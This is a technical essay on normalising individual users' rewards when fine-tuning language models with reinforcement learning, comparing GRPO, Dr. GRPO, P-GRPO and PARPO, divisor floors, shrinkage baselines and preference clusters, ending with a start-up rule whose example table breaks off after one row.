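Whether A and B should count equally depends on why A's scores lie so close together. A may simply avoid the ends of the scale. A difference of 0.05 in A's scores then means as much as 0.20 in B's, and a policy trained without division favours B only because B uses more of the scale. Or A may find most responses about equally good, in which case division sacrifices real gains for B to obtain differences that A hardly notices. The scores look the same in both cases, but a trainer could get some evidence by asking both users to score a few deliberately terrible responses. If A gives even those 0.70, A is probably compressing the scale.

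Philosophers and economists call this the problem of interpersonal comparisons of utility. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) study how to add up the preferences of different people, or the verdicts of rival moral theories, when each is measured in an arbitrary unit. They compare rules that equalise a statistic, such as the variance or the range from worst to best option, and judge them by whether they give everyone an equal say. They formalise this criterion in two ways. The equal-variance rule follows from reasonable axioms under both formalisations, while each competing rule follows under at most one. They tentatively conclude that equalising variance is the best rule of this kind.

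That argument supports division when nobody knows what A's 0.05 means. It is weaker when the trainer has outside evidence about the scale, because the unit is then no longer wholly arbitrary. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator on this work, concedes that the search for a principled rule failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that any such rule can be manipulated by lying if it respects unanimous preferences and doesn't make one party a dictator.

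Dividing by the standard deviation prevents users from gaining influence through the simplest kind of misreporting, which is to exaggerate every score. A user who doubles every deviation from their mean also doubles the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. But a user can still gain influence on a few prompts by giving neutral scores on the rest. Suppose someone's scores normally lie a distance $d$ above or below their mean, which gives advantages of +1 and −1. If they give the mean score on 99% of prompts and keep the old scores only on the 1% they care about most, the standard deviation falls to $d/10$ and the advantages on those prompts become +10 and −10. Equal variance fixes each user's average squared advantage, but users can still choose how to distribute it across prompts. This is arguably how it should work for a user who really does care about only one topic.

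Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also distinguish between equalising the spread within each decision, as GRPO does with single-user groups, and equalising it across all the decisions someone might face, as dividing by a user's overall standard deviation does. They prefer the second approach, partly because equalising within each decision can produce cycles in the group's preferences. For example, GRPO with groups of two turns any two untied rewards into +1 and −1, so adding up several users' advantages for the same pair of responses amounts to a majority vote. If three users rank three responses as X, Y, Z, as Y, Z, X and as Z, X, Y, they prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, each by two votes to one. With a single divisor per user, the size of the gap between two scores still counts, so a user can show that one choice matters more than another.

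Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord take the variance over the options someone might face, weighted by fixed prior probabilities. A trainer who applies their rule takes it over the responses the policy produces, and the probabilities of those responses change during training. When the probability of B's better response rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the standard deviation of B's rewards falls from 0.20 to 0.12. Dividing by the current standard deviation then raises B's weight by two thirds, just because the policy has learnt to please B.

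Researchers who train one agent on many tasks have a similar problem. Hessel and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt*, observe that tasks with larger updates affect learning more than equally important tasks with smaller ones. Clipping all rewards to the same range doesn't fix this, because some tasks yield rewards more often than others. PopArt instead normalises each task's returns (the rewards summed over time) by that task's own statistics. Similarly, users with pass-or-fail rewards have the same reward range but different pass rates. The premise of equal importance doesn't carry over to users, though, because the designer of a multi-task agent can stipulate that two tasks are equally important, whereas the trainer is trying to find out, among other things, how much a response matters to A.

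If the rewards come from a model trained on comparisons, a narrow spread can also mean that the user's choices were close to random. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives this user's noise the same weight as another user's firm preferences.

### Division within groups

The best-known objection to dividing by a standard deviation concerns GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of rewards across a group of responses to the same question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out that when answers are simply right or wrong, a question that the policy almost always gets right, or almost always wrong, has a small spread of rewards, so the division gives it more weight. They call this a question-level difficulty bias, and their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. Dr. GRPO also drops GRPO's division by response length, so its results don't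 isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the bias with a group of eight responses that splits seven to one, and describes GRPO as giving such groups the loudest voice. That is true of the odd response out. Its advantage has size 2.65, compared with 1 for every response in an even split. But it isn't true of the group's total effect on the weights. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards the update from one mixed group is

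$$g=\sigma_G\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),$$

where $\sigma_G$ is the group's standard deviation and $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average log-probability gradients of the right and the wrong responses. The standard deviation is 0.33 for a seven-to-one split and 0.50 for an even one, so the even split still moves the weights more. Without division the factor is $\sigma_G^2$, which is 0.11 for the seven-to-one split and 0.25 for the even one. Division therefore raises the lopsided group from 44% of an even split's influence to 66%.

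For large groups, dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. If the policy answers a question correctly with probability $p$, GRPO, which divides, follows the gradient of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, while Dr. GRPO, which does not, follows the gradient of $p$. The derivative of the arcsine expression with respect to $p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the reciprocal of the reward's standard deviation. Bay and Yearick apply this to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with known success rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In the large-group limit, problems with success rates below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total gradient with division and 13.9% without.

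The extra weight on hard problems can help. Bay and Yearick simulated 6,000 prompts with success rates drawn from Big-Math, and after 150 steps the hardest quarter had reached an average success rate of 0.99 with division and 0.88 without. But each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so raising one prompt's success rate could not lower another's. The simulation therefore leaves out a drawback of division in language models, where prompts share parameters and giving some of them more influence can worsen results on others.

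Per-user division removes the difficulty bias among one user's prompts, since they all have the same divisor, and puts a bias between users in its place. If user $u$'s rewards are pass or fail, with an overall pass rate of $p_u$ and an up-to-date standard deviation, the policy maximises

$$\sum_u 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_u}.$$

GRPO applies the arcsine to the pass rate on each prompt, while per-user division applies it to each user's overall pass rate. An increase of one percentage point counts 2.3 times as much for a user with a 5% pass rate as for a user at 50%. This favours users whom the policy serves badly, but it gives the same extra weight to a user at 95%, which is hard to justify on grounds of fairness.

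### Wang and colleagues' pass-rate example

While Liu and colleagues object that GRPO gives too much weight to extreme pass rates, Wang and colleagues object that it gives them too little. In an appendix, they calculate that GRPO's advantages have mean absolute values of 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0 for preference groups with pass rates of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, and conclude that the moderate group dominates the gradient. The two objections are compatible because dividing by the standard deviation gives extreme pass rates more weight than they would have in the plain average, but still less than a pass rate of 0.5.

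Wang and colleagues add that P-GRPO corrects the imbalance, so that every preference group contributes equally whatever its pass rate. Their own formula contradicts this. For a preference with pass rate $\rho$, P-GRPO subtracts $\rho$ and divides by $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, so with exact statistics the advantages are

$$\tilde A(\text{pass})=\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}},\qquad \tilde A(\text{fail})=-\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}.$$

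The appendix gives these same expressions for GRPO, and the mean absolute values are again 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0. For GRPO, the appendix assumes that each group's mean and standard deviation equal the long-run values, and the two methods coincide exactly when this is true.

In small groups they do differ, and P-GRPO comes out somewhat better by the appendix's measure. The clearest case is a group whose rewards are all equal. Bay and Yearick give its probability as $p^G+(1-p)^G$, which is 43% at a pass rate of 0.1 and eight responses. GRPO gives every response in such a group an advantage of zero, whereas P-GRPO gives each failure −0.33. Averaging over all possible groups of eight gives these mean absolute advantages:

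| Method | Pass rate 0.1 or 0.9 | Pass rate 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, eight responses | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| P-GRPO, exact statistics | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

P-GRPO reduces the imbalance but doesn't remove it. The measure also exaggerates the importance of groups in which all eight responses fail. At a pass rate of 0.1, these groups account for nearly four fifths of the difference between 0.42 and 0.60, but only about 5% of P-GRPO's expected update. They lower the probability of every response in the group, which gives the policy very little information about what would have passed. The rest of P-GRPO's update comes from groups with at least one pass. In those groups, GRPO divides by a group standard deviation of at least 0.33, and P-GRPO divides by the long-run value of 0.30.

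Mean absolute advantage is a poor guide to learning, which is clearer when a user's prompts vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the prompts have a pass rate of 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The overall pass rate is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5, and P-GRPO gives every pass +1 and every failure −1. The mean absolute advantage is 1.0, the same as for a user with a pass rate of 0.5 on every prompt. But the expected update is $p(1-p)/\sigma_p$ times the contrast between passing and failing responses, and this factor is 0.18 for the mixed user and 0.50 for the uniform one. Most of the mixed user's advantages reflect which prompts were easy. GRPO with eight responses has a factor of 0.21 on the mixed user's prompts, slightly more than P-GRPO.

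### Near-constant raters

Division does the most damage when a user's scores hardly vary. Suppose someone's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.001. A reward 0.01 above their mean then gets an advantage of 10, about ten times what A or B typically contributes, though the difference may only reflect an imprecise movement of the slider. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord make an exception only when the standard deviation is exactly zero. They leave such a scale unchanged, because someone who is indifferent between all options doesn't mind how their preferences are rescaled. In training, a standard deviation slightly above zero is harder to handle, because the user's rewards still update the policy.

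PPO's clipping offers little protection because it doesn't limit the advantage. The first gradient step on a fresh batch uses the full advantage of 10. Wang and colleagues argue that a small cluster standard deviation is safe because faster movement makes clipping start sooner. But they also report that the probability ratio stayed between 0.95 and 1.05 throughout training and that clipping almost never occurred. So clipping can't have kept their updates small, and they credit low learning rates and the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Their results are somewhat reassuring for clusters with many users, but an individual's standard deviation can be much smaller than a cluster's.

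They also write that as $\sigma_p$ shrinks, P-GRPO falls back safely to GRPO. By their formula, this happens only if $\sigma_p$ approaches the group's standard deviation $\sigma_G$ and stops there. If $\sigma_p$ falls below $\sigma_G$, the factor $\sigma_G/\sigma_p$ rises above 1 and the updates grow.

The trainer can protect against near-constant raters in several ways. The table compares them for one such rater, C, with a standard deviation of 0.001.

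| Remedy | Divisor for C | Divisor for A | Divisor for B | Advantage of a reward 0.01 above C's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 10 |
| add 0.05 to the standard deviation | 0.051 | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| minimum standard deviation of 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| move the variance 10% towards the pooled variance | 0.046 | 0.066 | 0.195 | 0.22 |
| clip the advantage at ±3 | 0.001 | 0.050 | 0.200 | 3 |

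Both P-GRPO and PARPO add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the divisor. If the constant only has to prevent division by zero, 0.000001 is enough, but C's advantage is then still 9.99. To restrain C, the constant has to be about as large as ordinary users' standard deviations, and then it affects those users too. Adding 0.05 halves A's weight and cuts B's by a fifth. Setting a minimum divisor instead restrains C without changing A's or B's weight. However, it creates a sharp boundary, with influence proportional to a user's standard deviation below the minimum and equal for all users above it.

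Shrinkage has no such boundary, but its target should be the average of the users' own variances, which is 0.02125 for A and B. The variance of all rewards combined would also include the gap between the users' means. The weight on the pool normally declines as data accumulate, which suits a new user, whose variance estimate is noisy, but not C. If the pool counts as ten ratings, C's divisor is 0.015 after 1,000 ratings and 0.002 after 100,000, so shrinkage gives less protection as the evidence grows that C's scores hardly vary. A trainer who uses shrinkage for new users therefore still needs a minimum divisor for established ones.

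Unlike the other remedies, clipping the advantage acts on single responses. With a limit of 3, rewards of 0.004 and 0.010 above C's mean get the same advantage, so the update no longer favours the better response. Clipping also affects users whose rewards aren't nearly constant. If a user's responses pass only 1% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.0995 and a pass earns an advantage of 9.95. A limit of 3 cuts that user's expected update by 69%. A trainer should especially want to keep the signal from rare successes for users whom the policy usually fails, so a floor on the divisor is the better tool here.

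PARPO has a variance floor of 0.000001, which equals a standard deviation of 0.001, the value that produced the advantage of 10. The floor also applies only when the trainer first stores a variance for the user. Later updates average in the variance of each new batch with no lower limit, so a run of batches with constant rewards pushes the stored variance below the floor. With a decay factor $\rho$ of 0.9, ten such batches reduce the standard deviation to 0.0006, and $\epsilon$ is then the only safeguard.

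When scores are coarse, a batch is quite likely to contain only identical scores. Zhang and colleagues test PARPO on ETAPP, a benchmark for personal assistants in which a language model rates personalisation from 0 to 5. Suppose the judge uses whole marks, the trainer rescales them to lie between 0 and 1, and a user's first four responses all get a 3. The stored standard deviation is then 0.001. If one of the next four responses gets a 4 and the others get a 3, the better response is 0.15 above the group mean. Its personalised advantage is 150 if the trainer divides before updating the variance, or about 5 if the trainer updates first with $\rho=0.9$. Under GRPO, it would be less than 2. PARPO adds the personalised advantage to a separate advantage for general quality, which is typically around 1, so with equal weights the response's general quality would hardly affect the total.

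The floor also affects PARPO's theoretical guarantees, because Zhang and colleagues' bound on the average error of the advantage is inversely proportional to $\sigma_{\min}$, their lower limit on the standard deviations. If $\sigma_{\min}$ is 0.001 and the stored means are off by 0.01 on average, the bound allows the advantages to be off by 10 on average.

### Choosing the floor from measurement noise

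How small a user's spread can be before it is too small depends on how repeatable their scores are. Suppose a user's repeated scores for the same response vary with standard deviation $\tau$, for reasons unrelated to the response. The variance of the user's rewards is then the variance of their real preferences plus $\tau^2$. Dividing by $d$ leaves noise with variance $\tau^2/d^2$ in the advantages. This noise doesn't bias the gradient, but it makes updates to the shared weights less precise.

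It might seem natural to set the floor at $\tau$, but that achieves nothing. A user with no preferences at all already has a standard deviation of $\tau$, so division turns pure noise into advantages with a variance of 1, as large as anyone else's. The floor has to be higher. If noise may contribute at most a variance of $h$, the floor is

$$f=\frac{\tau}{\sqrt h}.$$

With $\tau=0.025$ and $h=\tfrac14$, this gives the 0.05 used in the table. A stricter limit of $h=0.1$ gives 0.079, which is above A's entire spread and would reduce A's influence by more than a third.

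To estimate $\tau$, the trainer can show users some responses a second time, take the standard deviation of the differences between the two scores, and divide by $\sqrt2$. Repeat scores are easy to collect from a judge model, and averaging several independent judgements of each response also reduces the noise. Averaging four judgements halves $\tau$ and therefore the floor.

Rounding sets a lower limit on the noise, even for a perfectly consistent rater. If scores come in steps of size $q$ and spread over several steps, rounding adds error with a standard deviation of about $q/\sqrt{12}$. For a slider with a hundred positions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, that is 0.003, about three times the standard deviation implied by PARPO's floor. For whole marks from 0 to 5, rescaled the same way, it is 0.058, and with $h=\tfrac14$ the floor would be 0.12. Whole marks are therefore too coarse to justify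 equal influence for a user with a spread as narrow as A's.

A learned reward model needs a different test, because it usually returns the same number when it scores a response twice. Its noise comes from the fitting, so the trainer can fit several models to resampled comparisons and measure how much their centred rewards for the same user and response differ. The floor should also be relative, such as a fraction of the median user's standard deviation, because the overall scale of learned rewards depends on when training stopped.

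A single floor for everyone assumes that all users are equally noisy. If a user's standard deviation is 0.01 and the floor is 0.05, their advantages are a fifth of the normal size. But if repeated scoring shows that this user's scores vary by only 0.001, the same formula with $h=\tfrac14$ gives them a floor of 0.002, and their advantages return to normal size. The small differences between their scores are then real, though the trainer still doesn't know how much those differences matter to the user.

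## Users with little or no history

A user's running mean and standard deviation are unreliable until the user has rated several responses, so the trainer has to start with values from another source. An error in the starting mean only makes the updates noisier, but an error in the starting standard deviation changes how much the user's ratings influence training.

### Starting values

The obvious starting values are a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, which leave the first reward as it is. User A's rewards lie mostly between 0.70 and 0.90, so all of A's early responses look good, and training pushes up the worse ones almost as hard as the better ones. In an ordinary running average this lasts for one reward, because the starting value has no weight and the first reward replaces it. In an exponential moving average it lasts much longer. With a decay factor $\rho$ of 0.9, five rewards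 of exactly 0.80 bring a mean that began at zero only to

$$0.80\,(1-0.9^5)=0.33.$$

The stored mean comes within one standard deviation (0.05) of A's true mean after 27 such rewards, but within one standard deviation of B's after only four rewards of 0.30. Starting at zero is therefore worst for generous users whose rewards vary little.

After $t$ rewards, the $i$-th reward has a weight of $(1-\rho)\rho^{t-i}$ in this average. These weights add up to $1-\rho^t$, and the remaining $\rho^t$ is on the starting value of zero. Dividing the stored mean by $1-\rho^t$ corrects this and restores 0.80. AdamW, the optimiser that Zhang and colleagues use on one of their benchmarks, corrects its moving averages in the same way.

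A starting standard deviation of 1 is too large for rewards between 0 and 1, whose standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. If a moving average of the variance begins at 1, A's stored standard deviation is still more than twice its true value after 46 rewards, so A has less than half the intended influence until then. Starting the variance at zero and dividing by $1-\rho^t$ also avoids this, but the first few estimates are then very noisy.

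PARPO stores the mean and variance of a user's first batch and applies the moving average only from the next batch on. If the first batch contains one group of responses to one prompt, the user's mean and standard deviation equal the group's. PARPO's personalised advantages are then the same as GRPO's, which is reasonable for a new user.

What the trainer stores for later is less satisfactory. One of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks is SJAgent, an environment built from merchant data on a Chinese e-commerce platform. The policy there produces four responses per prompt, so a merchant's first batch may consist of four rewards for a single prompt. With the variance split assumed for A and B, the mean of such a batch has an expected squared error of

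$$\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{resp}}}{4}=0.01575+\frac{0.0055}{4}=0.0171,$$

compared with 0.0213 for a single rating. The four rewards are worth about 1.2 ratings on different prompts. The variance is off as well, because it contains only the differences between responses. Its expected value is 0.0055 instead of 0.02125, so the stored standard deviation is about half the right size and the next advantages are about twice as large as they should be.

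The first batch also keeps too much weight. Zhang and colleagues don't state a value for $\rho$, but with 0.9 the first of five batches accounts for 66% of the stored mean, compared with 20% in a plain average. This makes the stored mean about as precise as a plain average of 2.2 batches. Starting the average at zero and applying the correction above would make it as precise as a plain average of 4.9 batches.

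A lack of user history would not have mattered much on ETAPP-Hard, the harder version of a personal-assistant benchmark. Its 2,880 training instances cover only 16 user personas, an average of 180 each, so every persona soon has a history.

### P-GRPO's first rewards and its warm-up

P-GRPO's pseudocode begins with a count, a mean and a sum of squared deviations of zero, and updates them one reward at a time with Welford's method, which needs no stored history. Because it updates before it normalises, the first reward gets an advantage of zero. After the second reward, the mean is halfway between $r_1$ and $r_2$ and the standard deviation is $|r_1-r_2|/\sqrt2$. The advantage of the second response is therefore

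$$\frac{(r_2-r_1)/2}{|r_2-r_1|/\sqrt2}=\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\approx\pm0.71$$

whatever the two rewards are, if one ignores the small constant in the divisor. A drop from 0.80 to 0.79 counts as much as a drop from 0.80 to 0.10.

The advantages also depend on the order in which the trainer processes the responses. Suppose user B is the first member of a new preference cluster and the first group of responses has rewards of 0.50, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.10. The pseudocode gives them advantages of 0, −0.71, +0.58 and −0.87. The first and third responses have equal rewards, but only the third becomes more likely.

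Updating the statistics before normalising helps at this stage because it limits the size of the advantage. With $n$ rewards in the history, including the current one, the limit is $(n-1)/\sqrt n$, which is 1.15 for the third reward and 2.85 for the tenth. Normalising before updating has no such limit. If A's first two rewards are 0.80 and 0.81, their standard deviation is 0.007, and a third reward of 0.75 gets an advantage of −7.8. The pseudocode, which updates first, would give it −1.1. A trainer who normalises first to keep the gradient unbiased needs some other protection against small early standard deviations.

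Wang and colleagues describe a warm-up for P-GRPO that their pseudocode omits, and they describe it differently in two appendices. In one, the trainer records a preference group's rewards until it has a minimum number, $n_{\min}$, and computes the mean and variance from them. They don't specify whether the policy learns anything from those responses. In the other appendix, the trainer uses batch statistics until the variance estimate is stable. They don't give a value for $n_{\min}$ in either appendix.

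"Batch statistics" could mean the statistics of the group of responses to one prompt, in which case the method is GRPO until the threshold is reached. It could also mean the statistics of the whole batch, which would bring back the global baseline of 0.55 for A and B. The choice probably makes little difference for P-GRPO, because a cluster collects rewards quickly. Ten clusters of equal size would each receive 50 rewards within four batches of 128 responses. But for individual users who rate responses only occasionally, the warm-up could last for all of training, and their rewards would then always be normalised with batch statistics.

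### Combining the user's mean with everyone's

A warm-up ignores the user's own ratings up to a threshold and then relies on them completely. Shrinkage makes the transition gradual. Suppose a user has given $n$ ratings on different prompts, with an average of $\bar r_u$, and let $m_{\text{pool}}$ be the average of all users' means. The baseline is

$$b_u=w\,\bar r_u+(1-w)\,m_{\text{pool}}.$$

The user's average has a sampling variance of $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/n$, where $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}=\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}+\sigma^2_{\text{resp}}$. The pooled mean has no sampling error if there are many users, but it differs from this user's true mean by an amount with variance $\sigma^2_{\text{user}}$. The two errors are independent, so the expected squared error of the baseline is

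$$w^2\,\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{n}+(1-w)^2\,\sigma^2_{\text{user}}.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives

$$w=\frac{n}{n+\kappa},\qquad \kappa=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{user}}},$$

and the smallest possible error is $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/(n+\kappa)$. The pooled mean thus counts as $\kappa$ ratings from the user. $\kappa$ is also the number of ratings at which the user's own average becomes more accurate than the pooled mean.

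In a large population made up half of users like A and half of users like B, $\kappa$ is 0.02125/0.0625, or 0.34. After one rating, the expected squared error is 0.0159 with shrinkage, 0.0213 for the user's own rating and 0.0625 for the pooled mean. The user's single rating is a better estimate than the pooled mean because these users differ so much.

Now suppose users' means have a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.25, while the variance within users stays the same. Then $\kappa$ is 8.5, and it takes nine ratings for the user's own average to beat the pooled mean. The table gives the expected squared errors in both populations.

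| Past ratings | User's own mean | Pooled mean, $\kappa=0.34$ | Shrinkage, $\kappa=0.34$ | Pooled mean, $\kappa=8.5$ | Shrinkage, $\kappa=8.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 1 | 0.0213 | 0.0625 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0022 |
| 5 | 0.0043 | 0.0625 | 0.0040 | 0.0025 | 0.0016 |
| 20 | 0.0011 | 0.0625 | 0.0010 | 0.0025 | 0.0007 |

Shrinkage helps most when users differ little from one another. This comparison covers a user's first five ratings, with the pooled mean as the baseline for the first. When users differ a lot, shrinkage lowers the average squared advantage by only 4% compared with switching straight to the user's own mean, but when they differ little, switching raises it by about 30% compared with shrinkage. A trainer who doesn't know how much users differ therefore loses almost nothing by using shrinkage.

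Researchers have begun to use shrinkage baselines in training language models, but they pool across prompts, not users. Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Variance*, pull each prompt's mean reward towards the batch mean. Their best weight on the batch mean is $v/(s+v)$, where $v$ is the sampling variance of a prompt's mean and $s$ is the variance of the true means across prompts. With users in place of prompts, $v=\sigma^2_{\text{within}}/n$ and $s=\sigma^2_{\text{user}}$, and the formula reduces to $\kappa/(n+\kappa)$, as above. To keep the gradient unbiased, *Shrinking the Variance* uses the leave-one-out mean for the prompt and excludes all of that prompt's rewards when computing the batch mean and the weight.

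In experiments on mathematics with four responses per prompt, shrinkage improved accuracy by 2.3% to 5.5% in relative terms over the leave-one-out mean. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained with a reward model fitted to human preferences, shrinkage raised the win rate from 55.3% to 56.7% on one version of the Arena-Hard benchmark, from 5.6% to 7.4% on a harder version, and from 20.2% to 23.4% on creative writing. Gradient variance fell by 11% to 67% in the four settings where it was measured. These results are decent evidence that pulling a noisy mean towards a pooled one helps, but they don't show whether it helps with new users, because a single reward model scored every response and there were no per-user reward levels to estimate.

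Anyone who applies Zeng and colleagues' method to users should estimate $s$ by subtracting the estimate of $v$ from the scatter of the observed means, using zero if the result is negative. Zeng and colleagues use the scatter itself, which includes sampling noise, so their estimate is around $s+v$. The weight on the batch mean is then near $v/(s+2v)$, which can't be much above one half even if all prompts have the same true mean. For users with $\kappa=8.5$ and one rating, the weight would be 0.47 instead of 0.89, and the expected squared error would be 0.0065 instead of 0.0022.

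*EBPO* (2026) uses the same kind of weighted average for right-or-wrong rewards, pulling a group's success rate towards the policy's overall success rate. With rewards of this kind, shrinking a new user's pass rate also gives a usable standard deviation, so the spread needs no separate estimate. If the first three responses fail, the user's own pass rate and standard deviation are both zero, so dividing by the standard deviation is impossible. With a pooled pass rate of 0.5 and $\kappa=4$, the estimated pass rate is $(0+4\times0.5)/(3+4)=0.29$, and the formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ gives a standard deviation of 0.45.

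### The spread takes longer to learn

For other rewards, the trainer has to estimate the standard deviation separately. If the rewards are roughly normal, its relative error after $n$ ratings on different prompts is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2(n-1)}},$$

which is 27% after eight ratings and 10% after fifty.

Errors on the low side do the most harm because the trainer divides by the estimate. With exact statistics, the mean squared advantage is 1. If the trainer uses a user's first $n$ ratings to normalise the next one, it is

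$$\left(1+\frac1n\right)\frac{n-1}{n-3}$$

for normal rewards and $n$ above 3. That is 3.75 after four ratings, 1.6 after eight and 1.06 after fifty. After two or three ratings it is infinite, because two or three scores fall very close together often enough for the occasional enormous advantage to dominate the average.

The variance can be shrunk like the mean, with $n-1$ in place of $n$ because the trainer has to estimate the mean as well. For normal rewards, the number of ratings' worth of weight on the pooled variance is

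$$\kappa_v=\frac{2\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma_u^4]}{\operatorname{Var}(\sigma_u^2)},$$

where the expectation and the variance are taken over users. For A and B this is 4.6, over thirteen times the value of 0.34 for the mean. After eight ratings, the user's own data have 96% of the weight in the mean but only 60% in the variance. So the trainer should rely on the pool for the variance long after the user's own ratings determine the mean.

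Shrinkage temporarily reduces A's influence. Even if A's own variance estimate is exactly right, the shrunk standard deviation is 0.10 after eight ratings and 0.064 after fifty, compared with a true value of 0.05. A's advantages are therefore half their proper size after eight ratings and about three quarters after fifty. This seems acceptable, because a divisor that is too large only makes the policy learn more slowly from A, whereas one that is too small lets a few of A's ratings move weights that all users share.

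If the delay is a problem, a trainer can average the logarithms of the standard deviations instead of the variances. On a logarithmic scale, an estimate that is half the right size is as wrong as one that is double. With this method, A's divisor after eight ratings would be about 0.055. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, the method needs the floor on the divisor from the start.

### Clusters as a smaller pool

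The starting mean and variance can come from a preference cluster instead of from all users, and they fit a new user better when the cluster's members are more alike. Suppose clustering removes 90% of the variance between users like A and B. The variance left within clusters is then 0.00625, which is also the expected squared error of the cluster mean for a user with no ratings. A trainer who shrinks towards the overall mean would need about three ratings from the user to get the error that low.

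If users fall into distinct types, a system can soon infer a user's type from their ratings. In the population of A's and B's, if rewards are normally distributed, a user whose first reward is 0.80 has about a 99% probability of being like A. Estimating the user's mean as an average of the two types' means, weighted by these probabilities, gives an expected squared error of about 0.004 after one rating, a quarter of the error from shrinkage towards the overall mean. Shrinkage takes a weighted average of the user's rating and the pooled mean, so it can't take into account that no user in this population has a true mean of 0.55.

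Real users probably don't separate so neatly. Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, propose clustering users as a compromise between training one reward model for everybody and training one per user, which they consider impractical. They divided 21 annotators of Reddit summaries into two clusters and trained a reward model for each. The two models picked the preferred summary 53.2% and 52.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for a single model covering all annotators and 50% for guessing. The gains from clustering are tiny, and the researchers report no significance test.

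Their clusters also look unstable. They represented each annotator by a learned vector and measured how similar the vectors were. With vectors of length 8, they list the pairs 8 and 9, 6 and 8, and 1 and 4 as strongly alike. With vectors of length 16, they instead list 3 and 5, and 5 and 15. The filtered training data contain about 2,000 comparisons per annotator, so assigning a new user to a cluster after two or three ratings would be harder still.

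Users assigned to the wrong cluster get the wrong baseline and also distort the baseline for the others in that cluster. If a fraction $e$ of the A's are in the B cluster and the same fraction of the B's are in the A cluster, the expected squared error for a new user is $0.25\,e(1-e)$. This is 0.0225 at an error rate of 10%. At 50%, when the labels are random, it is 0.0625, the same as for the overall mean. Wang and colleagues likewise found that random labels removed almost all of P-GRPO's gain over GRPO.

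A misplaced user fares much worse than the average. With 10% of users misplaced, the B cluster has a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so a user like A in that cluster gets an advantage of about +1.9 for an ordinary response. P-GRPO never corrects this, because it fixes each user's cluster and keeps no individual statistics. If the trainer also keeps an individual mean and shrinks it towards the cluster's, with $\kappa$ computed from the variance remaining within clusters, five ratings remove about 84% of the misplaced user's offset.

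Smaller clusters are more uniform but take longer to accumulate rewards. With batches of 128 responses, fifty equal clusters would need about twenty batches to collect 50 rewards each, and a cluster with 1% of the users would need about forty. Wang and colleagues saw larger gaps between their best and worst clusters with 30 or more clusters, which they attribute to too little data per cluster. However, the gap also tends to grow by chance as the number of clusters increases. A trainer can reduce the problem of limited data by shrinking each cluster's statistics towards those of the whole population, just as each user's statistics are shrunk towards the cluster's.

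The basis for the clusters also matters. For MovieLens, a set of film ratings, Wang and colleagues grouped people by age, gender and occupation, so a new user has a cluster before rating anything. But users with the same occupation, or even the same tastes, can differ in how severely they score. Wang and colleagues could ignore this because their rewards came from checking the model's answer against the film the person watched next. When the scores come from people, clusters used to supply a starting mean and variance should reflect how people score as well as what they like.

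### A start-up rule

The following rule puts these pieces together for a trainer who collects ratings from individual users.

1. Before training, have a sample of users rate responses from the starting policy, with at least two prompts per user. Estimate the mean, the average variance within users and the variance between users' true means, and from these compute $\kappa$ and $\kappa_v$. Give every user equal weight in the pooled mean. If users like A rated nine times as often as users like B, the average over all ratings would be 0.75 instead of 0.55, and its expected squared error for a new user would be 0.1025 instead of 0.0625.
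2. When a new user arrives, take the pooled mean and variance from the user's cluster if there is a reliable one, and from the whole population otherwise.
3. When a reward comes in, compute the baseline and the divisor from the ratings before it:

$$b_u=\frac{n\,\bar r_u+\kappa\,m_{\text{pool}}}{n+\kappa},\qquad d_u^2=\frac{(n-1)\,s_u^2+\kappa_v\,v_{\text{pool}}}{n-1+\kappa_v}.$$

The divisor $d_u$ is computed from $s_u^2$, the variance of the user's own ratings, and $v_{\text{pool}}$, the average variance within users. If the user has fewer than two ratings, it is computed from $v_{\text{pool}}$ alone. In both cases, a floor applies to $d_u$. If the same user has scored several responses to the same prompt, the leave-one-out mean of that group replaces $b_u$, so only the divisor needs a history. The reward is added to the user's statistics only after the advantage is computed, and several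 responses to one prompt count as roughly one rating.

The rule has no warm-up threshold, because the weight on the user's own ratings grows automatically as they accumulate. The table shows the rule applied to a new user with A's true mean and standard deviation, whose first four ratings, on different prompts, are 0.82, 0.76, 0.80 and 0.84. The pool is the population of A's and B's.

| Method | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
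|---|---|---|---|---|
| moving average from zero, divisor 1 | +0.82 | +0.68 | +0.65 | +0.63 |
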